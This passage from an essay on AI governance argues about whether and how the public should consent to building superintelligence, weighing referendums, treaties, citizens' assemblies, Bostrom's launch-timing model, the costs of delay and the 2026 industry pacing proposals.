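Small risks also add up. If each of five stages carried a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. People who would refuse a 10% risk might accept five 2% risks one at a time. They should therefore set a limit on the total risk at the start and count each stage's risk against it.

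Companies would also spend more at each stage, which would make it harder for voters to say no, as Austrians must have found when they voted on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant after it was complete. Having each approval expire automatically helps, because it puts the burden of making the case on whoever wants to continue.

The last stage would be fundamentally different if it meant giving up control permanently. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person should not be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up. A vote for a superintelligence that people could never overrule would resemble that sale, except that the majority would also be selling the minority. It is doubtful that any vote could authorize this. If people could still shut the system down, they could withdraw their consent.

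### A referendum, a treaty or an assembly

A worldwide referendum would be the most direct answer to Harris's question, "Did they ask us?", but it would be very hard to organize. The largest election so far, India's in 2024, drew about 642 million voters and took six weeks. A world vote would have to reach several billion adults, many of whom live under governments that don't hold honest elections. Voters would also have little reason to study the subject, and some would use the ballot to punish a politician, as some Austrians may have done in 1978.

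A treaty ratified by parliaments fits existing law much better. Governments could inspect one another's data centers and punish violators, and legislators have staff to read the evidence. But the public would have a say only through elections about other issues, and companies can lobby a few hundred legislators more easily than a whole electorate.

The rules for when a treaty takes effect can let a single country block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. That was a bad rule for a ban, since one holdout can leave every country free to test. The same rule might suit a treaty that permitted superintelligence, since a holdout would then delay permission to build it.

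A mini-public followed by a vote combines some of the advantages of both. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman recommended in 2017 that the country legalize abortion, and in a referendum the next year 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. British Columbia went further and let an assembly of 160 citizens design a new voting system for the province. In 2005 almost 58% of voters approved it, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the province kept the old system.

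An assembly could write the options for a vote on superintelligence, which would keep companies and governments from leaving out the ones they disliked. It could also publish the best arguments on each side for everyone to read before voting. The assembly would lose much of its value if the developers picked its experts. It would also need a treaty, because otherwise one country's refusal would only move the work abroad. The best procedure is probably a treaty under which every country with a frontier developer waits, then assemblies in as many countries as possible, then national votes on the options they write.

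### Counting the votes

Someone would have to combine the national results. Suppose approval requires the consent of countries with two thirds of the world's population. India has almost 18% of the world's people and China about 17%, so together, with about 35%, they could block approval, though neither could alone. The United States, Britain and the European Union together have only about 10%, so they couldn't block it. They could still refuse to allow superintelligence on their own territory.

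Smaller countries might object to two governments having so much power and ask that a majority of countries also approve. But that would let a very small minority block approval, since the smaller half of the UN's members together have only about 4% of the world's population.

A two-thirds rule that counts whole countries could also be met with nearly two thirds of humanity opposed. If 51% of people vote yes in every approving country and everybody in the other countries is against, the share of humanity in favor is 2/3 × 0.51, or 34%. Requiring a two-thirds majority inside each approving country raises the figure only to 44%. To guarantee that at least half of humanity is in favor, each approving country would need a yes vote of 75%. It would be simpler to add up individual votes and require two thirds of them to be in favor, alongside any rule about countries.

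A procedure can count individual votes only where people can vote freely. If V-Dem is right that 72% of people live in autocracies, free countries have about 28% of the world's population, so their votes alone could never reach two thirds of it. Any workable rule would have to accept some governments' signatures in place of their citizens' votes. Such an agreement between states could make superintelligence lawful, but it couldn't show that those citizens had consented to it.

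## Does waiting for consent wrong the people who want superintelligence?

Assemblies, national votes and a treaty would take years to organize, and about 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure what kills them, many would die because of the wait. The woman of 40 with a fatal illness could fairly complain that nobody asked for her consent to the delay. If people need her consent before they endanger her, it seems strange that they don't need it before they delay her cure.

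A vote might not help her. Only about 0.7% of people die in any year, so the dying are always a small minority, and a different one each time. Voters who lose an election can campaign in the next one, but she would be dead by then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes how the delay could continue indefinitely. If the people who influence the launch are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, a new group will have its own reasons to wait when those decades end.

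### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom was one of the first philosophers to warn about superintelligence, so the paper shocked some of his admirers. He argues that building superintelligence is like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He considers the comparison with Russian roulette misleading because not building it is no safer in the long run.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would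 be 33%.

Developers could also wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let p be the risk of disaster today and r the rate at which research shrinks it. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the chance with it (1/1,400). The wait that gives people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if the result is negative. The table shows the best wait if research cuts the risk by 10% of its remaining size each year. Each row adds an assumption to the row above it.

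| Assumptions | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year adds less to a long life | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

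Most of these waits are far from reckless, but the risk at launch is still very high. In the last row, developers who start with a 50% risk and wait 8.4 years would launch with about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

Bostrom also thinks safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so he suggests moving quickly until developers can build it, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. He lists many ways an earlier pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, chips might pile up and make progress dangerously fast once it resumed, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He says none of this is a policy recommendation.

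Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people would quote the paper as support for acceleration anyway. Soon afterwards, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarized it in *Import AI 445*. He wrote in the heading that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it", but added that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

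The model counts only people now alive and only the length and quality of their lives. Another commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this way of counting as the whole truth, but that voters and governments care much more about living citizens than about people who may exist in future millennia. That describes politics fairly, but most politicians would still be appalled by a plan that risked leaving no next generation.

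Averages also don't show who bears the losses. Bostrom notes that the risk x can stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years would be an improvement under the simplest model, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Nearly everyone would call that monstrous, which suggests that life expectancy alone can't determine what developers may do to people.

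### What a year's delay costs

In Bostrom's formula, a 10% risk justifies waiting only if research can reduce it by about 2 percentage points in the first year. But the formula uses a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year for everyone, and the real rate is about 1 in 140 because most deaths come in old age. For a short delay, it is better to count the deaths directly.

Suppose superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to about 60 million deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. The year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8.2 billion).

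A smaller benefit lowers that bar. If superintelligence prevented only a third of deaths, 20 million people would die because of the year's delay, and the bar would be about 0.24 points. If it cured diseases but not aging, and gave each person who would have died another ten years, the bar would be about 0.15 points, because extinction would take around 50 years of life from the average person.

Counting future people lowers the bar much further. If 100 billion people would be born over the coming centuries if humanity survived, and each counts as much as someone alive today, the bar falls to about 0.06 points. Other threats to humanity then matter more than the deaths from disease. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total extinction risk when the danger from AI is high relative to other dangers, and to increase it when the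 danger from AI is relatively low. If engineered plagues and similar threats had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and superintelligence would remove that chance, the bar would rise from 0.06 to about 0.16 points.

Consider again a superintelligence that has a 10% risk of causing extinction if developers build it now and a 5% risk if they wait ten years. Waiting is clearly better if only extinction counts. But about 600 million people would die during those ten years, while cutting the risk by five points would save about 410 million people now alive on average. So if superintelligence would end all deaths, people now alive would do better on average if developers didn't wait. If it would prevent only half of them, the delay would lead to 300 million preventable deaths, and waiting would be better.

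Nobody knows how fast research would reduce the risk or how many deaths superintelligence would prevent, so these figures can't show that a particular delay is right. But they show that anyone who wants to wait owes people who are dying a reason to think the time will be used well. A year of waiting without any safety research would lead to more deaths and achieve very little, unless the public used it to decide.

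Even if the only goal is to save the most lives, the people who decide when to launch may be poor judges. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but he also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept still larger risks. A 70-year-old executive who hopes to live for centuries has a motive to launch earlier than his grandchildren would want.

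### Endangering people and failing to save them

Even if building now would save more lives on average, it might still wrong the people it endangered. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. They may drive past one person in trouble elsewhere if the five would die if they stopped. But if someone is trapped on the road, they may not drive over him to reach the five. Most people agree, and the usual explanation is that a duty not to kill is stronger than a duty to save.

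On this view, the woman with the fatal illness has a claim to be helped, but other people have a stronger claim not to be endangered by a launch. Her cure can't justify killing them, though she might reasonably ask how likely their deaths are.

Her best answer is that a ban stops other people from rescuing her, which is worse than failing to rescue her. A man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is far worse than a bystander who can't be bothered to help. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion makes a similar complaint about a treaty against superintelligence. It argues that the systems people fear could also help design a universal vaccine, so a ban might block the tools that humanity needs to protect itself.

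But whether it is wrong to stop a rescuer depends on what the rescuer is about to do. A police officer who closes the road to keep the jeep from crushing the trapped man isn't like the man on the beach, even if the five then drown. So the fact that a ban would stop developers from building superintelligence doesn't show that they are permitted to build it. The patient first has to show that they are permitted to endanger everyone else to save her.

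Her complaint grows stronger as the danger shrinks. Ambulances slightly endanger pedestrians when they go through red lights, and we let them because the patient inside needs help. If superintelligence carried a one in ten million chance of disaster, holding it back for years while people died would be very hard to defend. If the chance were 10%, releasing it would be like letting an ambulance drive through a crowd.

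She also has a strong claim to any help that doesn't endanger others. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom accepted that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, and hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress. Governments that hold back superintelligence therefore have a duty to put much more money into specialized medical AI. If that halved the number of deaths, it would also halve the harm of waiting another year for the rest of the cures.

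### Does the demand for consent favor the status quo?

Bostrom replies that the status quo isn't safe either. A rule that requires public approval for a dangerous change but not for a dangerous lack of change seems to favor whatever already exists.

In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this kind of bias. If people think a change in one direction would be bad, we should ask whether the opposite change would be good. Suppose we already lived with a superintelligence that had ended disease but had a 10% chance of killing everyone within a year. Switching it off would bring back the 60 million yearly deaths. Someone who would neither build it in our world nor switch it off in that one is probably just attached to the way things are. Someone who would switch it off at a 10% risk but keep it at a one-in-a-million risk is consistent, as long as she would also build it at a one-in-a-million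 risk.

The test shows that people should accept superintelligence if the odds are good enough, but not that companies can build it without permission. A heart patient is in danger with or without an operation, but the surgeon still has to ask her. People who want to change everyone's chances of survival need authority to do so, while those who leave others alone don't. A government that bans superintelligence is also using power over people, so it needs authority too. It can get that authority from its voters for a ban at home and from a treaty for a ban abroad.

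Bostrom's own surgery analogy supports the same conclusion. Kulveit objected that the paper leaves out the patient's preferences, as if a planner could schedule the surgery. Bostrom answered that the patient "presumably gets to make the final decision" and that he was only helping to inform it. That is a good defense of his calculations, but it implies that humanity, the patient in this analogy, has to be asked.

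The mathematician Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that it is reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He expects that an average person, asked what chance of extinction they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would give a figure below 1% or respond with an insult.

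Bostrom argues that old, sick, poor and miserable people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A farmer in Malawi might therefore want superintelligence more than the comfortable people in rich countries who worry about imposing it on him. Bostrom also admits that people's preferences may not match their narrow interests. A grandmother, for example, may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. Neither side should assume it knows what the farmer would say when it could ask him.

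### Is it paternalism?

Some people who want superintelligence could say that the rest of us are treating them like children. Paternalism means restricting people's choices against their will for their own good. A law that makes adult motorcyclists wear helmets is a standard example. A law against drunk driving isn't paternalistic, even though it protects the driver, because the danger to other people would be enough to justify it.

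A ban on building superintelligence is like the law against drunk driving. The ban would be paternalistic if only the developers and their willing customers could die, but they would be risking the lives of eight billion people, who have an ordinary right to protection. Someone who wants to take a 10% risk with her own life can't complain of paternalism when other people stop her from imposing that risk on them.

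Haggstrom points out that it would also be "a kind of paternalism", and a very dangerous one, to defend a fast launch by saying that people are confused about their own preferences and would want it if they thought clearly. Bostrom doesn't make that argument, but a company that launched first and expected people to be grateful afterwards would be relying on it.

The charge of paternalism has force when the danger falls on people who accept it. Suppose a dying man wants to try an AI-designed drug, knowing it may kill him sooner. Since 2018, American federal law has let patients with life-threatening conditions try some unapproved drugs. Supporters of public consent to superintelligence have no reason to object, because the man is risking his own life. If they kept such drugs from him out of fear of superintelligence, he could fairly accuse them of paternalism.

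Minorities who want ordinary AI products can make a related complaint. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley argues that society should obviously allow a product that a quarter of people like, half hate and the rest don't care about. He compares a ban to letting a town that is 80% Catholic vote on whether its Muslims may build a mosque. Democracy gives people control over how they are governed, but it doesn't entitle a majority to impose its idea of a good life on everyone else. The argument works well for chatbots, though neighbors can reasonably vote on data centers, which use land and electricity. Masley makes an exception for risks, including existential ones, that citizens never agreed to.

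The hardest case is a superintelligence that is harmless. Suppose a majority votes it down because they think that people need work to give their lives meaning, or that it is wrong to live for centuries. The dying minority would have a powerful objection, since the majority could keep their jobs as a hobby and refuse the treatments, but would instead be letting people die to protect their own view of how people should live. Someone who thinks that any great change requires public consent would have to accept this result, which is a strong reason to require consent only for changes that pose grave danger or give some people power over others. Under that narrower requirement, the public could still decide who controlled a harmless superintelligence, since its owner might otherwise rule everyone, but it would have no right to keep the treatments from those who wanted them.

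### Should people who know more decide?

When people have had the power to refuse a risky technology, they have accepted it about as often as they have turned it down. Townhall's prediction that a frightened public would vote down most inventions is more pessimistic than that record. Nobody is proposing a vote on every advance, only on one that its own makers think could kill everyone.

The philosopher Jason Brennan has a more serious objection to letting the public decide. In *Against Democracy* (2016) he argues that most voters know little about politics and reason badly about what they do know, because a single vote almost never changes the result. He compares them to a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. Just as the defendant has a right not to go to prison on such a verdict, Brennan thinks citizens have a right to have important political decisions made competently.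 He is willing to consider giving more power to people who know more, a system he calls epistocracy. A patient could use his argument against neighbors who vote to delay her cure because of a film they saw.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" An accountant may know much better than you how you should spend your money, but that gives him no right to spend it. Estlund thinks that political power has to be justifiable to everyone subject to it, apart from people whose objections are unreasonable, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the wise are. Superintelligence is an extreme example. LeCun and Yampolskiy are both experts, but LeCun thinks catastrophe is very unlikely and Yampolskiy thinks it is almost certain, so choosing which of them to trust would amount to making the decision. Many of the people who know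 the most about these systems also work for the companies that want to build them.

Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a computer called Landru whose expertise nobody doubts. It writes better laws than politicians do and takes account of what everyone wants. Slater thinks something would still be missing if Landru made all the decisions, because the public would no longer authorize them. He compares this to an assistant ordering new office furniture without asking her employer, who can feel wronged even if he would have ordered the same furniture. Slater adds that people can't authorize a decision unless they understand enough about it.

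Brennan can reply that voters, unlike an employer choosing his own furniture, have power over other people, including the patient, and that their ignorance can kill her. That is the strongest part of his argument, but it supports caution about approving superintelligence as much as about refusing it. If an ignorant majority has no right to delay a cure, it also has no right to expose everyone to a 10% chance of death. Brennan discusses a council of knowledgeable people that could veto laws but not make them. It could stop the public from approving a reckless launch, but it couldn't launch anything the public had refused.

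There is also evidence that ordinary people judge better than he suggests, at least when they have time to listen. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in more than 3,500 criminal trials what verdict they would have given. Judges and juries agreed in about 78% of the cases, and they didn't disagree more often when the evidence was difficult. Lay panels on gene technology and telecommunications also coped well with technical material. But jurors hear days of testimony and panel members spend whole weekends preparing, while most voters do neither, so these results support holding an assembly before a vote more than they support a snap referendum.

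Fear of a technology isn't always a sign of ignorance either. In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet the League members expected nuclear power to cause fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list. They ranked it first because they thought a single accident could be catastrophic and because the people exposed to it had little control, whereas experts mostly ranked risks by expected deaths. A voter who worries more about everyone dying together than about the same number of deaths spread over many years may have different values from the experts rather than a worse grasp of the facts.

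## If consent is required, how slowly must superintelligence arrive?

If people should hear evidence before they vote, they need time to hear it. But a rule that nobody may build superintelligence until the public agrees sets no minimum delay, and elected bodies can authorize very grave things quickly. Congress declared war on Japan on December 8, 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with a single vote against. If two thirds of the world's voters approved superintelligence next spring after an honest campaign, the argument from consent would provide no reason for further delay.

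A slow pace doesn't amount to consent. Developers could spend 30 years building superintelligence without asking anyone and still wrong the people they endangered.

### How long it takes to ask

How much delay consent requires depends on when developers could build superintelligence and when the public could finish deciding. If superintelligence is 25 years away, a public that started now would finish long before then, and developers would not have to slow down. If it is two years away, the public almost certainly needs more time, judging by how long similar decisions have taken.

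| Decision | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, DNA research | Moratorium, 1976 | Final rules, 1977 | 7 months |
| Ireland, abortion | Assembly's first meeting, 2016 | Referendum, 2018 | 19 months |
| Finland, nuclear waste | Company's application, 1999 | Parliament's approval, 2001 | 2 years |
| Netherlands, nuclear power | Start of the national debate, 1981 | Government's decision, 1985 | About 4 years |
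| Treaty on chemicals that destroy ozone | Signing, 1987 | Taking effect, 1989 | 16 months |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | Adoption, 2017 | Taking effect, 2021 | 3½ years |
| Treaty banning chemical weapons | Signing, 1993 | Taking effect, 1997 | 4¼ years, after more than a decade of talks |

Suppose the countries with frontier developers first agree to wait, which takes one to four years on this record. Citizens' assemblies then need six months to a year to write the options, and the campaign and first vote take about another six months to a year. A second vote a year later, to check that opinion has lasted, brings the total to three to seven years.

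Governments could save time by convening the assemblies while diplomats negotiate. They could also lose a decade, as the negotiators on chemical weapons did, or voters might first say "not yet". The estimate is rough because most of the world's countries have never voted on the same question, but it suggests that getting consent would take years rather than months or decades. If developers could build superintelligence in two years, they would have to wait another one to five years.

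### The case for decades

Some philosophers think humanity should take much longer over its largest decisions. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that once people have made themselves safe from extinction, they should enter a "long reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. The philosopher William MacAskill has imagined it lasting tens of thousands of years. Ord estimates that each year of delay would reduce the number of galaxies humanity could ever reach by only about one part in five billion.

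A more modest version of the idea could support waiting decades for superintelligence. People correct their moral views slowly. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, but Switzerland didn't do so in national elections until 1971. Institutions also take time to develop. The first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, but the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970. Aguirre, who wants institutions that can handle superintelligence before anyone builds it, could fairly guess that they would take 25 years to develop.

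Waiting 18 years would also let today's children decide for themselves, since all those still living would be adults. But more than two billion children born during the wait would be too young to vote, so no wait is long enough to include everyone.

The long reflection fits the argument from consent less well than it first seems. Ord's version begins after the great dangers have passed, and MacAskill's assumes that people already have access to far more intelligence than they do now. Superintelligence might therefore make the reflection possible. Whether superintelligence should come before or after the reflection depends on whether people could still change their minds once they had it.

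The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need something like a world government to stop everyone from acting, and that people might never manage to end it. There is also little reason to expect agreement at the end, since philosophers have been arguing about utilitarianism for more than two centuries. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, each decade of delay would also mean more deaths that it could have prevented.

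People can consent before they have settled the deepest questions. A woman may agree to a risky operation without first deciding what makes a life worth living. She needs to understand the risk and the alternatives, which takes a good conversation with her doctor. So anyone who wants to wait for decades needs a reason other than consent, such as the state of safety research or a belief that humanity isn't wise enough yet. The public could accept that reason and vote for a 20-year wait, but the argument from consent doesn't require one.

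### What the proposals of 2026 would use the time for

Most of the proposals that AI companies and their employees made in 2026 would provide much less time than that, and none of the proposals reserves any of it for a public decision.

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, both senior at Anthropic, argued for a worldwide agreement to temporarily pause or slow frontier AI so that the world could adjust (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down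 at the time. A month earlier, Amodei had written that policies which merely keep options open were not enough.

The signatories wanted time to address risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Oversight could include a public vote, but their statement doesn't mention one. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that, in response, Anthropic spoke of slowing down "so society can prepare", and Altman spoke of giving society time to "harden around these new capability levels". People can only prepare for a hurricane, but superintelligence will arrive only if somebody builds it, so the public could also decide whether that should happen.

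The letter is still useful to people who want public consent. Voters can't refuse superintelligence unless governments have a way to make developers stop, and the signatories asked for one.

In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the time, but by 2026 he thought it could be used to study the current models and make their successors safer. He also welcomed the chance for public deliberation, but a year or two is barely enough for one country to do what Ireland did, and far too little for a treaty followed by votes around the world.

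One step of Amodei's plan is called "Democratic Coordination", but "democratic" refers to the countries where the companies are based. Those companies would agree among themselves on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where the law is an obstacle. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted them to start without waiting for legislation, because passing laws takes time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

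In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period before a new frontier model may help build more capable ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself and said it might extend the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also postponed the start of training its next model from November to January, which seems to be what Common Dreams called a halt in its report on Sanders's speech.

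A waiting period matters most when progress is fastest. If AI systems could otherwise produce a successor every 30 days, a 60-day wait would stretch each cycle to 90 days and cut the pace to a third. Over ten generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 20 to 30 months, and waits of 14 days would add less than five. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI calls the proposed periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. For consent, the problem is that the wait ends on schedule even if most people object.

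Other parts of the November essay give the public a larger role. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law and an agency to have the power to stop a training run, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls close to a license to train. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law, so California could in principle require its voters to approve superintelligence. But Common Dreams reports, citing a social media post by Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, that the only bill promoted by lobbyists for Amodei's company, Anthropic, would override some state AI laws.

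OpenAI would tie the pace to capability rather than to fixed dates. It proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). Each threshold would be a natural point to ask the public to approve the next stage. But OpenAI says society must answer the question and sets no date for doing so, and Parekh points out that it also proposes no role for government and no enforcement. Voters would also need to know what a system at each threshold could do and whether people could still overrule it, which a perplexity score doesn't show.

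### If one country waits and another builds

Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. People who care about consent should take this objection seriously, because if Americans wait for a vote while China builds superintelligence, they face its risks without having had a say.

Four colleagues of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft treaty mentioned earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, which is less time than Cambridge took to decide about its own laboratories. Even a pause by both countries would probably gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

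This is a good argument against waiting alone, but it doesn't give Americans the right to build superintelligence. If they built it first, the other 96% of humanity would bear the risk without having a say. Chinese officials could make the same argument about Americans, so the remedy is for both countries to wait.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks America's lead is large enough to make the worry manageable, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would help a great deal. If it was yes, the race would be the only obstacle, and an agreement could remove it. If it was no, his case would rest on AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, and the public is entitled to judge both.

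Each side of an agreement needs a way to check on the other. The MIRI draft relies on frontier training needing thousands of expensive, specialized chips. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work, and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Aguirre also thinks governments could enforce limits on computing power, since only a handful of companies make the chips.

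The counter-reply is that algorithms matter too. As they improve, a secret project can do more with the same computing power, so a limit that is safe today may not be safe in ten years. The draft would therefore also restrict some research, but inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which are much easier to evade than a count of chips. The draft acknowledges that new methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

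This is a serious problem for a halt that lasts for decades, but less so for one that lasts three to seven years, because algorithms would have less time to improve. The authors also expect verification to get harder the longer governments delay, so the halt would have to start before the public debate. If no agreement were possible, the race would be a reason to ask voters quickly, as Congress was asked in 1941, but not a reason to skip asking them.

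### Does a halt need consent too?

A halt restricts people who never agreed to it, and the MIRI draft says the halt it proposes could last for decades. The draft accepts that this halt would give up America's lead in AI, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that the halt would open some paths to authoritarian power, though by its account fewer than the present course does.

The proposal quotes the 2025 Statement, but its halt would end when developers could build superintelligence safely, whether or not the public wanted it. An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The proposal would let only a few parties change the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. Two governments, one of which holds no free national elections, would therefore decide for everyone when the halt should end.

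A short halt needs much less consent than that. Cambridge's council imposed its moratorium before its review board had heard any evidence, and it would have been silly to let the experiments continue during the inquiry. Judges likewise freeze disputed property before they know who owns it. But a 30-year halt would govern a whole generation, and nobody can justify that as an emergency measure.

Countries that refuse to join are the hardest problem, because under international law a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't accepted it. The draft treaty would first offer these countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, then turn to sanctions and visa bans, and finally, if necessary, "disrupt" the development of superintelligence, which could mean sabotage or even air strikes.

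The best defense of this is that a country building superintelligence would be endangering everyone else, and you may use force to stop someone from playing Russian roulette with your life. That justifies stopping a country from building superintelligence, but not every rule that makes inspection convenient. A university in Kenya that wants 20 chips to forecast the weather endangers nobody, yet it would have to keep them in a monitored building under rules that Kenya may have had no part in writing.

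The enforcers would also be judges in their own case. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq because it believed the reactor would produce a nuclear weapon, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. A better route is through the Council, which in 2004 ordered every state, including those outside the relevant treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. If the United States and China were leading the halt, neither would have a reason to veto a similar order on superintelligence. The order would then legally bind every state, although a decision by the Council's 15 member governments is still not public consent.

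Consent to the halt could come afterwards, if the treaty set a date for it. The treaty might require governments to hold a first vote within five years, with building superintelligence as one of the options, and another every few years after that. The halt shouldn't lapse if they missed the date, because developers could then build without anybody's approval. But if the treaty set no date, people who wanted superintelligence could make the same complaint about the executive council that Harris makes about the six executives.
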